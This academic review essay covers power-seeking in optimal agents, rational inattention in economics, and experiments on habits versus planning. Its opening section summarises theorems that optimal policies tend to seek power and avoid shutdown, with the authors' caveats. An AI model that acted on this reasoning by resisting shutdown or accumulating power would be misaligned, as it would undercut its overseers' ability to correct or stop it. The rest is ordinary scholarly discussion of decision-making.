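Some means are useful for such a wide range of ends that they recur almost everywhere, money being the usual example. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version of this claim. They ask which actions are best for most of the reward functions that an agent in a given environment might have. They measure a state's POWER by the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from there, averaged over reward functions and leaving out the reward of the state itself:

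POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Suppose the left branch of a fork leads to end state A, and the right branch leads to a choice between B and C. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. A gets the 3 in two of them, so going left is best in those two cases and going right is best in the other four. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns each case in which A is best into a different case in which going right is best, so going left can't be best in more than half of the cases.

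Turner and colleagues extend the argument to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such agents end up in the larger of two similar sets of end states. Being shut down is usually a single end state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. For example, an optimal Pac-Man player would avoid immediate death under most ways of assigning rewards to states, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

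"Most" here counts every reassignment of the rewards equally. Designers don't pick reward functions at random, though Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to specify one that gives no incentive to seek power. Greater POWER also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

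Limited computation can also reverse the ranking. In another example, one state leads to two outcomes that any agent soon finds. A second state leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With random rewards as before, an optimal agent has more POWER in the second state (3/4 versus 2/3). An agent that can't find the rare actions can reach only one outcome there, so it does better in the first state (2/3 versus 1/2).

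The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the prediction applies to trained agents only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

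The theorems also don't imply that an agent stores a value for POWER. In the fork, an agent that wants C goes right because C is there, whether or not B is there too. B matters only in the average over agents with different goals, or to an agent whose goals will change.

### When the reason does not recur

Suppose an agent's goals do change because the rewards at the fork are shuffled before each visit. It could store the rule "go right" and then choose the better of B and C. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the rule is wrong a third of the time and loses 1 point each time it is wrong, so it is worth using if working out the better branch takes effort equivalent to more than a third of a point. With rewards of 100, 2 and 1, the rule is still wrong only a third of the time, but it then loses 98 points, or about 33 per visit on average. Proving that a means is useful for most goals therefore doesn't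 settle whether an agent should pursue it by default, because that also depends on how much the agent loses in the exceptions.

A subgoal can recur even when the reason for pursuing it changes. The courier's route to the bridge is the same for every parcel, so the courier can store the route and read the label each morning to see whether that day's delivery needs it. A courier who stores a high value for being at the bridge could go there without reading the label. Suppose reading the label takes 0.5 points of effort, one parcel in ten is for the near side, and a wasted trip loses 20 points. Skipping the label then saves 0.5 points a day but loses an average of 2, so it is worse than reading the label however many deliveries there are. If only one parcel in a hundred is for the near side, the average loss is 0.2 points, and skipping the label gains 0.3 points a day.

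Participants in the 2014 town experiments seem to have learned that the bottleneck was an important place while still checking whether a particular trip went through it. Some questions concerned trips within one side of town, where the bottleneck was not on the shortest route. Participants answered 98% of all the questions correctly, and on these trips they rejected the bottleneck faster than they rejected other places.

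## Rational inattention and sticky rules in economics

The courier who skips the label follows a rule that is right on most days, and reading the label every day would take more effort than it saves. Economists analyse this trade-off under the name rational inattention. Christopher Sims introduced the idea in papers of 1998 and 2003, and macroeconomists used it to study why economies adjust slowly to shocks. In his approach, the agent can see the facts that would improve a decision, but taking them in uses up attention, so the agent takes in only as much as the decision justifies.

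### The price of information

Sims made attention costly in proportion to the information that an agent processes. The measure comes from information theory. An agent's uncertainty is its entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability it gives to state k of the world. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when it thinks every state equally likely. Paying attention brings a signal that lowers entropy on average. The mutual information between the signal and the state is the size of that average drop, and the agent pays

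cost = λ × (entropy before − average entropy after)

Here λ is the payoff that the agent gives up for each unit of information.

The sign in the hallway names one of three equally likely doors, so its entropy is log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. Reading the whole sign removes all of that entropy. Learning only whether the sign is green removes 0.64, because two times in three the agent still can't tell red from blue. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify measuring information by the reduction in entropy. They imagine an agent that asks yes-or-no questions, with a cost proportional to the expected number it asks. A question whose two answers are equally likely removes 0.69 units of entropy.

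The agent can choose to learn about anything, and it can choose imprecise information, such as a signal that leaves it only 80% sure. This is more flexible than the 2011 model of Keramati and colleagues, where the agent learns either an action's exact value or nothing.

### A default adjusted by today's payoffs

Matějka and McKay worked out how such an agent behaves when it chooses among separate options. If today's payoffs are v, it takes option i with probability

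Pᵢ(v) = P⁰ᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

P⁰ᵢ is the agent's default probability of taking option i, which equals its average probability of taking i across the situations it expects to meet. The default depends on the agent's prior beliefs and on λ, the penalty per unit of information processed, but not on current payoffs. When λ is zero, the agent always takes the best option. As λ rises, the agent relies more on its default.

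The agent also has to choose the default well. For every option that it sometimes takes, the best default satisfies

E[ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P⁰ⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ) ] = 1

where E averages over the possible states. In the hallway, fetching the key pays 7 on a red morning, 3 on a blue one and −1 on a green one, and staying always pays 0. Solving the condition gives these results:

| λ | Default tendency to fetch | Chance of fetching on a green morning |
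|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 68% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

On red and blue mornings the agent fetches the key at least 99.8% of the time at every price. In the second row, the weight on fetching is its default of 0.77 times e^(−1/0.5), or 0.77 × 0.135 = 0.104. Staying has a default of 0.23 and a payoff of 0, so its weight is 0.23. The chance of fetching is therefore 0.104/(0.104 + 0.23), or 31%.

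Once λ reaches about 0.92, the agent never looks at the sign. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that, in general, an option with a default of zero is never chosen, however good it is today. The remaining options form the agent's consideration set. An agent that fetches the key every morning can therefore be using its attention optimally, even though it stores no value for the key.

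The default can nevertheless look like a value. Matějka and McKay show that it works like a bonus of λ log P⁰ᵢ added to each option's payoff. At λ = 0.5, the bonus favours fetching over staying by 0.61 points. Someone who knew the prizes and λ but saw only the choices might conclude that the agent values the key itself at 0.61 points. The bonus only reflects how often fetching has turned out to be worthwhile.

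The theory treats learning about the world as effortful but assumes that the agent can work out the best default without effort. It therefore avoids the regress by assumption, and it describes the best that an inattentive agent could do.

### Inertia and delay

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) extended the theory to an agent that makes repeated choices and can learn about a changing world before each one. Because the agent's past actions carry information, its default now depends on them, though still not on the true state. When λ = 1, the agent behaves like an ordinary chooser with a penalty of −log q on each action, where q is the default probability of that action given its past actions. An action with a default probability of 10% has a penalty of 2.3, and one with a default probability of 90% has a penalty of 0.1.

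In their simplest example, an investor decides in each of two periods whether to hold an asset and earns 1 point for each correct decision. The two answers are equally likely at first, and the right answer changes between the periods with probability γ. If γ is 0.1, what the investor learns in the first period is useful in both periods, so it is worth learning enough to be right 86% of the time. Repeating that decision in the second period is then right 79% of the time. If learning were just as hard but there were only one decision, it would be worth learning only until one was 73% sure. The investor therefore learns nothing more in the second period and repeats its first decision. Steiner and colleagues find that the investor behaves this way whenever γ is below about 0.16.

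This differs from a preference for the status quo, though an observer might confuse the two. If the right answers in the two periods were unrelated, this investor would switch half the time, while one who preferred the status quo would switch less often.

The same thing happens over an unlimited number of periods. When the state of the world tends to persist, so do the agent's actions, and in the long run each choice depends only on the current state and the agent's last action. Free information can make the agent choose correctly less often, because an agent that will see its payoff at the end of each period has less reason to gather information now. It is still better off, because it saves more by gathering less information than it loses through mistakes.

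To explain delay, Steiner and colleagues replace the price of information with a limit κ on how much the agent can process in each period, and charge c for each period of waiting. For a middle range of waiting costs, the agent's accuracy when it finally acts is

e^(κ/c) / (1 + e^(κ/c))

whichever period it acts in. If κ is twice c, that is 88%. Decisions are slowest when the capacity is neither small nor large. An agent with little capacity gains too little by waiting, and one with a lot soon knows enough to act.

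### Reasoning about what is good

Agents in these models know what to do with a fact once they have it. *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences* (Ilut and Valchev, 2024) instead models an agent that sees its situation perfectly but is unsure how good each action is in the long run. The agent holds an estimate and a margin of error for every pair of action and situation, and it expects similar pairs to have similar values.

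Experience improves these estimates at no cognitive cost. After each action, the agent corrects its estimates by comparing the reward it received with the one they implied, as in the temporal-difference rule. The correction is larger where the agent is more uncertain, and it spreads to similar situations. The agent can also reason, for example by simulating possible futures. Following Sims, Ilut and Valchev make the cost of reasoning proportional to the entropy it removes.

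In Ilut and Valchev's model, the best policy is to reason until uncertainty falls to a target level, which is higher when reasoning takes more effort. Suppose the target is a variance of 0.5. In a new situation with a variance of 2, the agent reasons until it reaches the target. Once practice has lowered the variance to 0.4, the agent doesn't reason at all. Daw and colleagues also based the choice on uncertainty, but the animal in their model ran both systems and then discarded one answer. Ilut and Valchev's agent instead uses Bayes's rule to combine reasoning and experience in a single set of beliefs.

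Under this rule, an agent with no wish to experiment has the same target in every situation, so it will think hard even about an uncertain option that has almost no chance of being the best. In the 2011 model, the value of perfect information about that option would be close to zero.

This agent stores an estimate of value, which can be out of date while its margin of error is still narrow, as with the cache in the 2011 model.

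### Habits as rules without values

Cognitive scientists derived the same formula from a different limit. In what Lai and Gershman (2021) call policy compression, an agent can carry only so much information from its situation to its action, measured by the mutual information between situations and actions. In the hallway, "always fetch the key" needs none, and "fetch it unless the sign is green" needs 0.64 units. The best policy within this limit follows Matějka and McKay's formula, with the long-run values of actions in place of payoffs and the overall frequency of each action as the default. Ilut and Valchev cite both theories as examples of explaining random choice by rational inattention. In their own model, choices are random because the agent wants to experiment.

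Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits Without Values*, explain how an agent could acquire such a default without calculating it. Doing something in a situation makes the agent more likely to do it there again, whether or not a reward follows. Only the goal-directed system uses values. In a simple version, the strength of the habit of fetching moves a tenth of the way towards 1 each day the agent fetches the key and a tenth of the way towards 0 each day it stays, so the strength is a running record of how often the agent fetches. Steiner and colleagues prove that the best default equals the agent's average behaviour, so a habit built by repetition is roughly the right kind of quantity to serve as the default.

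However, it can supply a badly outdated one. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent has always fetched the key, so its habit strength is 99%. Someone empties the red room and tells the agent. Fetching now yields −3 on red mornings, and the agent immediately uses that value in the formula. The table compares this agent with one that also works out a new default, which is 38%.

| Chance of fetching the key | Red morning (−3) | Blue morning (3) | Green morning (−1) |
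|---|---|---|---|
| New default, 38% | 3% | 92% | 18% |
| Old default, 99% | 83% | almost 100% | 97% |

The agent with the old default has no stored value for the key and knows exactly what would result from the walk, yet it goes to the hook on most red mornings. Its habit weakens by only about half a percentage point on the first day. A default of exactly 100% would never change, because the formula would multiply the weight of staying by zero.

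In both accounts, the agent keeps a rule, in the form of a tendency to act, but no cached value. The outcome devaluation test alone therefore can't identify why a behavior persists. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have an outdated value for the lever, or it may keep pressing simply because it has done so many times before.

### Sticky prices

A shop that keeps its price for months while its costs change is also following a sticky rule. Early models of inattentive firms explained why the general price level responds late to changes in monetary policy, but in these models each firm changed its price all the time, which real shops don't do. Later models let the firm choose what to learn about as well as how much. Matějka and McKay cite work by Matějka and Sims showing that an inattentive agent may limit itself to a few options even when it could choose any number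 in a range. An inattentive shop would then move between a few prices, keeping the current one until it learned enough to justify another.

Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021), in *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, built a model of regular and sale prices along these lines. The model is easier to solve because they used a result by Steiner and colleagues, that an inattentive agent behaves like one that sees the true state but incurs a penalty for departing from its default. They calibrated the model to price records from retail stores. The calibration can show that inattention is able to produce realistic prices, but it is modest evidence because the parameters are chosen to fit those prices, and a model with a direct cost of changing prices might fit them as well.

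### Shopping on autopilot

Landry, Webb and Camerer's neural autopilot theory applies an arbitration model to shoppers. Camerer and Li write in *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits* that a habit takes over when the reward from the habitual choice has been reliable. The theory makes predictions about elasticities, the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. Suppose a shopper always buys the same tuna at $1.00. If a rival brand drops from $1.10 to $0.80, a shopper on autopilot may not notice. If the usual brand rises to $1.20, the purchase is less rewarding than expected, so the shopper compares brands and may then discover the rival's lower price. The shopper's response depends on which brand's price changed as well as on the gap between the two prices.

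Webb, Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on purchases of canned tuna. In *Comment on: A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit*, Pakes (2023) accepted that a simple model without forward planning suits such a small purchase, and noted that theirs is close to rational inattention because shoppers reconsider only after a large enough change. But he asked whether the data support the model's implication, as he understood it, that the more often people have bought a product, the smaller the change that makes them reconsider. He also questioned the assumption that shoppers who reconsider know how good every product is, which conflicts with the idea that comparing products takes effort and is least plausible in a large market such as cars. Finally, he pointed out that some people buy the same tuna every week because they like it.

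Levine's dissertation supports that last doubt. Using a large database of shopping transactions, Levine separated the effect of past choices from people's lasting tastes. Past choices had no effect on which brand of packaged goods people bought, but they strongly affected where people shopped for groceries and affected purchases of addictive products to varying degrees. If this is right, much of the loyalty to supermarket brands comes from taste, while habit affects the choice of shop.

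Pakes also questioned whether the estimated effect of price was reliable, and an experiment by Bray and colleagues (2024) gives reason for concern. They had 82 stores of a grocery chain in the American Midwest set 389,890 random prices for 409 products over 35 weeks. In these stores the average elasticity was −0.34, so a 10% price rise would cut purchases by about 3.4%. In 34 comparison stores, where prices varied as usual, the standard method gave an elasticity of about −2.0, which is about six times too large. Inattention could explain the weak response in the experiment, but shoppers who notice the price and need the product anyway would also respond weakly.

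Shoppers may also buy the same product repeatedly because it is the easiest to find. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds the effort of identifying options to the usual theory. Choices lean towards features common among the products on offer when options are hard to identify, and towards the agent's default when the state of the world is hard to learn. A shopper may therefore keep buying the most widely stocked brand without having a habit.

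### Inattention or the cost of adjusting

Changing course can itself cost money. A shop has to print new labels, and a family that moves has to pay for the van. Steiner and colleagues show that within any one problem, an analyst can't tell from a good fit whether people stick with a choice because of such a cost or because of inattention. Under inattention, choices depend only on the payoff minus a virtual cost, and a real cost of the same size produces the same choices.

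The two explanations come apart when the problem changes, because a real cost stays the same and a virtual one moves. Steiner and colleagues apply this to a well-known study by John Rust of when a bus company replaces engines. In an invented version, one engine in five is worn out. Replacing an engine gains 4 points if it is worn and loses 2 if it is sound, and λ is 1. An inattentive company replaces 21.6% of its engines. An analyst could fit this behaviour perfectly by assuming that each replacement carries an extra fixed cost of 1.29 points. Now the price of an engine rises by 1 point:

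| | Replacements before | Replacements after |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive company | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Analyst's prediction with a fixed cost | 21.6% | 18.0% |

The analyst underestimates the fall in engine replacements by about a quarter, because a higher price discourages the company from checking whether engines need replacing as well as from replacing them. Steiner and colleagues expect that studies finding surprisingly high costs of moving house for work similarly underestimate how much a subsidy would increase moving, because the subsidy would also encourage people to find out about wages elsewhere.

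Adding an option gives a sharper test. Suppose B always yields 0.5, and A yields 1 in a rare condition, which holds a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.5, an inattentive agent always takes B and never checks which condition holds. Now add C, which yields 5 in the common condition and −5 in the rare one. This gives the agent a strong reason to check, so it takes C in the common condition and A in the rare one. Adding C raises the share of A from zero to a quarter. Matějka and McKay prove that standard models of random choice can never produce such a rise, and a fixed penalty on each option doesn't change that.

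In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) had people decide whether to buy or decline individual assets. Switching was free and all the relevant information was on hand throughout, but participants' decisions still depended on their past ones. Models of habit formation couldn't account for the pattern, so Khaw and Zorrilla proposed that people reuse earlier decisions to save mental effort and reconsider only from time to time. The experiment shows that inertia doesn't require adjustment costs, at least in the laboratory. Adjustment costs and inattention probably both contribute to inertia in shops and labour markets, and the experiment can't show how much of it comes from inattention.

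Outside the laboratory, an analyst who sees both the true state and the choices can estimate the virtual cost from how often people take each action, and treat the rest as real payoff. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) also allows the cost of information to vary with circumstances and tastes to differ. This separation relies on the assumption that the cost of attention is proportional to mutual information. Matějka and McKay write that their results depend crucially on that cost function, and a different one would divide the same stickiness differently between inattention and the cost of adjusting.

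## Experiments with mental load, time pressure and stress

Economists mostly have to infer the effort of thinking from people's choices, but experimenters can raise it directly by giving people a second task, a tight deadline or a stressful experience. The 2005 model of Daw and colleagues and the 2011 model of Keramati and colleagues both imply that people will then plan less and rely more on cached values. Most experiments show the fall in planning much more clearly than they show what replaces it.

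### The two-step task

Much of the evidence comes from the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and colleagues introduced in 2011 to distinguish model-free from model-based choice. On each trial the player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a red pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a blue pair 30% of the time, and B has the opposite odds. The player then picks one symbol from the pair, which determines the chance of winning. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

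Suppose the player chooses A, makes the rare transition to the blue pair, and wins. For simplicity, each pair has a single value, which starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each new result. The win raises the blue pair's value to 0.75. A planner calculates that A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so it switches to B. A caching agent ignores the transition and raises A's stored value to 0.75 because choosing A led to a win. B's stored value stays at 0.5, so the agent repeats A. After a common transition, the two agents would make the same choice.

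People do some of both, so analysts fit a mixture. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, use this version:

P(a) ∝ exp(β_mf Q_mf(a) + β_mb Q_mb(a) + p·rep(a))

Q_mf is the cached value of the first choice, Q_mb is its planned value, and the two β weights set how strongly each affects the choice. The last term adds a bonus p to the symbol the player chose last time. The table omits this bonus and shows how often a player repeats A, first with weights of 2 on caching and 3 on planning, then with the planning weight cut to 1.

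| Last trial (player chose A) | Caching agent | Planner | Mixture, planning weight 3 | Mixture, planning weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeats | repeats | 69% | 65% |
| Common transition, no win | switches | switches | 31% | 35% |
| Rare transition, win | repeats | switches | 55% | 60% |
| Rare transition, no win | switches | repeats | 45% | 40% |

Analysts compute two scores from such data. The cache score is how much more often the player repeats a choice after a win than after a loss, averaged over both kinds of transition. The planner score is how much larger this effect is after common transitions than after rare ones. In the 2011 experiment, 17 people played 201 trials each, and both scores were reliably above zero. This result rules out pure reinforcement of the first choice, and Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods.

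The last two columns show why it is hard to tell whether a cached value has taken over. Only the weight on planning differs between them. The planner's score drops from 28 points to about 10, while the cache's score stays at about 24 or 25. The 2011 analysis used a single weight to split control between planning and caching, so their shares added up to 1. On that scale, the cache's share in this example rises from 40% to 67%, although the cache affects the choice as much as before.

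### A second task

Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013), in *The Curse of Planning*, had people do a demanding second task while they played the two-step task. In one version, two digits appear with the first pair of symbols, for example a small 8 and a large 3. After the payoff, the player has to recall which side held the higher number or which held the physically larger one. Under the extra load, players planned less and relied more on model-free learning. This balance shifted from trial to trial as the load came and went, and players' choice times reflected how much computation their strategy needed. A general loss of interest would not explain such quick changes, so this is good evidence that planning draws on a limited mental resource.

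The effect of mental load is weaker evidence that stored values take over from planning. The player holds the digits in memory from the first choice until after the payoff, so the load is present during both choice and learning. A player who remembers choosing A and winning, but not which pair the win came from, can only credit A, and that player's choices would look model-free because of a gap in memory.

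Worthy, Otto and Maddox (2012), in *Working-Memory Load and Temporal Myopia in Dynamic Decision-Making*, found more direct support for cached values using a different game. People chose between two options. One always gave a larger immediate reward but lowered later rewards from both options, while the other gave a smaller immediate reward but raised later rewards from both. People under load chose the immediately better option more often, whether or not it was better in the long run. A model that tracks each option's recent average reward, which is a cached value, usually fitted their choices best. Without load, the best-fitting model was usually a rule of repeating a choice after a good result and switching after a bad one. Load therefore moved people from one simple strategy to another, so the experiment provides little evidence about planning.

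Gershman, Markman and Otto (2012) suggest that load might interfere before the choice, while cached values are being updated. In four experiments they changed the value of a later state and tested whether people adjusted an earlier choice that led to it. The results fitted a design like Sutton's Dyna, in which choices come from cached values and a model updates those values by replaying experience. If that is right, a second task can stop the replay, and people then act on an outdated value. Without the load they would still act on a cached value, but a more up-to-date one.

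Training can also remove the effect of load. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had people play the two-step task over three days. On the first two days, one group alternated between blocks with and without a second task that added load, while another group played only without it. On the third day, both groups alternated. After this training, load no longer impaired model-based choice. The result held across two studies and several methods of analysis.

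This result is hard to reconcile with the 2005 and 2011 models, in which practice makes the cache more reliable and so gives it more control. Practice may instead have made planning easier, or replaced it with rules that give the same choices. A player could learn to choose B after a win on the blue pair and A after a loss on it, and to do the opposite for the red pair. These four rules reproduce every entry in the planner's column of the table without looking ahead. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan raised this possibility in their 2015 paper "Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?" On this reading, the trained players had worked out the consequences once and stored the result as a policy, which left little for the load to disrupt.

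### Stress

Otto, Raio and colleagues (2013), in *Working-memory capacity protects model-based learning from stress*, combined the two-step task with an acute stressor. They measured the stress response by the rise in the hormone cortisol in saliva. People with a stronger response planned less, but their model-free learning from cached values did not change. The loss of planning was greater in people with low working-memory capacity. The researchers could not randomly assign the size of the cortisol response, so people who respond strongly to stress may differ in other ways that also affect planning.

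Chronic stress may also be associated with less model-based choice. In *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making Processes*, 95 healthy people filled in a questionnaire about stressful life events, took a test of mental speed and played a two-step game. Those who reported a lot of stress and were also slow on the test relied less on model-based choice. The study only compared different people, so it can't show that stress caused the difference.

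*Stress prompts habit behavior in humans* (2009), by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, used outcome devaluation instead. Participants underwent a stressful or a control procedure, then learned two actions, each rewarded with a different food. They then ate their fill of one food and took the usual test without rewards. The control group chose the action for that food less often, while the stressed group kept choosing it as before.

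The stressed participants' failure to avoid the unwanted food looks like a habit, but stress had also left them with less explicit knowledge of which action brought which food. People who don't know which action leads to the unwanted food can't avoid it, so the stressed participants would have failed the test even if they were trying to plan. Because the stress came before the learning, the experiment can't show whether stress changed how people chose or what they had learned.

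In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, Meier, Staresina and colleagues (2022) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes. Under stress, the signals carried less information about the outcome people were working for and more about the response they were about to make. A stronger link between a situation and a response fits a stored policy at least as well as a stored value.

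Stress does not reduce planning in every experiment. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, stress left the model-based parameters unchanged but altered the model-free response to bad outcomes. Control participants tended to stay with an option even after a bad outcome. Stressed participants did this less, and they forgot older results more slowly. If both this result and the cortisol result are right, the effect of stress probably depends on how strongly a person responds to it, and perhaps on whether the game involves losses.

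### Time pressure

In the standard two-step task, the player can plan fully or use the cache for the first choice, and there is little in between. The three-step game of Keramati and colleagues has room for a middle course, the "plan-until-habit" strategy. Players choose twice and arrive at one of four end states. Each choice leads to its usual destination 70% of the time. One end state at a time holds a point, which stays there for about five rounds and then moves. After a win, agents that look different distances ahead make different opening moves on the next round:

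| Transitions on the last, winning round | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses cached values | Uses only cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| Common, rare | switches | repeats | repeats |
| Rare, common | switches | switches | repeats |
| Rare, rare | repeats | switches | repeats |

The full planner tries to return to the end state that held the point. If both transitions were rare, the same opening move is the usual way to get back there. The agent that looks one step ahead tries to return to the middle state it passed through, regardless of what came next.

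Keramati and colleagues gave 15 people two seconds for each response and another 15 people 0.7 seconds. The pattern of full planning was stronger in the group with more time, both after wins (p = 0.011) and after rounds without a win (p = 0.027). The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after wins (p = 0.034), with no such difference after other rounds (p = 0.9). When the researchers fitted mixtures of strategies to the opening moves, the hurried group put more weight on planning one step and then using cached values. The best-fitting mixture for each group left out pure habit, so the hurried group still looked ahead.

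These fits are also the best evidence in this group of experiments that people use cached values when they cut planning short, because a one-step planner in this game needs some estimate of the reward at the end. Cushman and Morris's idea that reward strengthens whatever goal a person was aiming for can't explain the data, because it predicts that people repeat the opening move after every win.

At the second choice, only one step remained, so the model allowed either planning or pure habit. Habit had an average weight of 0.37 in the group given two seconds and 0.59 in the hurried group. As in the 2011 analysis, the weights sum to 1, so a fall in planning would also raise the weight on habit.

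The hurried group also played more rounds than the other group, 500 compared with 350. Under both the 2005 and the 2011 model, extra practice would itself shift control towards the cache. With only 15 people in each group as well, the study can't show how much of the difference between them came from the deadline.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues used time pressure to reveal habits that people can normally override. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019), people practised matching symbols to key presses for four days, and then the experimenters changed some of the matches. People learned the new matches easily and made few mistakes when they had time. When they had to respond within roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds of seeing a symbol, they often pressed the old key. With more practice, the old response was ready sooner, so people made this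 mistake more often. The old response evidently always starts to form, but with enough time people replace it before acting.

This is strong evidence that a stored response can persist after the goal changes. But people only had to press the key that went with each symbol, and the experiment doesn't show that they had stored a value for pressing it. The same problem arises with sequences of actions. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people who had practised a sequence had 0.6 seconds for each response. The models that fitted best let the strength of the habit grow with the number of repetitions. At least half of the participants also adjusted how much the habit influenced them, depending on whether it agreed with their current goal.

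Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and reward. Seventy people steered a character across a grid, with six seconds to make four moves and collect a target number of points. The researchers changed the grid every 20 trials and the target within each block, so a route that had earned many points was often no longer the best. The model that best fit people's choices combined planning with a tendency to repeat earlier routes, regardless of what they had earned. Miller and colleagues had proposed this kind of value-free habit, and it could account for some of the inflexible behaviour that researchers have attributed to a cache in other experiments.

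### Trying to create habits by long practice

*Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit and colleagues, reports five failed attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation through long practice. One used a procedure based on the experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that had seemed to show the effect.

Eva Pool and colleagues then organised a larger test, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (2022). Four laboratories followed a preregistered plan and varied how long people trained. Longer training did not make people's behaviour more habitual overall. In an exploratory analysis, people with low levels of emotional stress became more habitual as they trained, while people with high levels already behaved habitually after moderate training. This pattern would fit with the stress experiments,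 but it needs to be tested in a new study.

These failures have several possible explanations. Laboratory training may be too short for people to form a habit. The test may also give them time to replace the habitual response, as Hardwick and colleagues suggest. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model in which practice makes planning shallower gradually, without the sudden switch that the 2005 and 2011 models predict. In a task that takes one or two steps, even shallow planning would take into account that the person no longer wants the food.

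### Misread instructions and missing planners

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare question whether choices in the two-step task are evidence of cached values at all. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they gave players fuller instructions, including a story in which the first choice was between magic carpets and the wind sometimes blew a carpet to the wrong mountain. These players made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare also showed that pure planners with mistaken ideas about the game can appear to mix planning and caching, and found that many players misunderstood it.

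For example, suppose a player wrongly believes that the links between the symbols and the pairs change from time to time. After A leads to the blue pair, this player thinks A has a 60% chance of leading there again and B has a 60% chance of leading to the red pair. The red pair is worth 0.5. If the player has just won on the blue pair, it is worth 0.75, so A is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65 and B is worth 0.60, and the player repeats A. After a loss, the blue pair is worth 0.25, so A is worth 0.35 and B is worth 0.40, and the player switches. The player plans each choice but makes the same choices as the caching agent.

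The same objection applies to the experiments on load. A distracted player may misremember the rules or the last transition, and planning with wrong facts can look like using a cached value. Load still changes how people choose, but a model-free score can't identify a cached value unless the analyst knows what the player believes about the game. On the other hand, better instructions may have made planning easier or more appealing, and players could have had cached values that didn't affect their choices. Collins and Cockburn (2020) argue more broadly, in *Beyond simple dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, that sorting behaviour into two systems can distort the questions researchers ask.

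The planner's score can also be too high. Holton and colleagues, following Akam and colleagues, point out that this happens when the best option stays the same for long periods. In their version of the task, one final symbol had an 80% chance of a win, the other three had an 8.3% chance, and the best symbol changed every 32 trials. The common transition had a probability of 75%. If a player makes the right first choice, and picks the best symbol when it is on offer, about 83% of trials will have either a common transition with a win or a rare transition without one. If the player makes the wrong first choice, only about 11% will. A planner tends to repeat its first choice after such trials, so a player who has settled on the right first choice and simply keeps making it will seem to be planning. Holton and colleagues corrected for this by adding a separate term for whether the last choice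 had been the right one.

With that correction, no group showed significant planning. The 69 participants included 30 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead thought to matter for planning, 19 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people with an average age of 62. Over 288 trials, all three groups made the right first choice more often than chance. They repeated choices more often after winning, but the pooled planner's score did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.37).

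Every group took longer to make the second choice after a rare transition than after a common one, so they had learned which transitions to expect. The missing signature doesn't show that these people couldn't plan or didn't understand the game. Holton and colleagues suggest age as one likely reason for it, since older people usually show less model-based choice in this task. Another is that planning earns hardly more than caching in this game, so there is little reason to make the effort.

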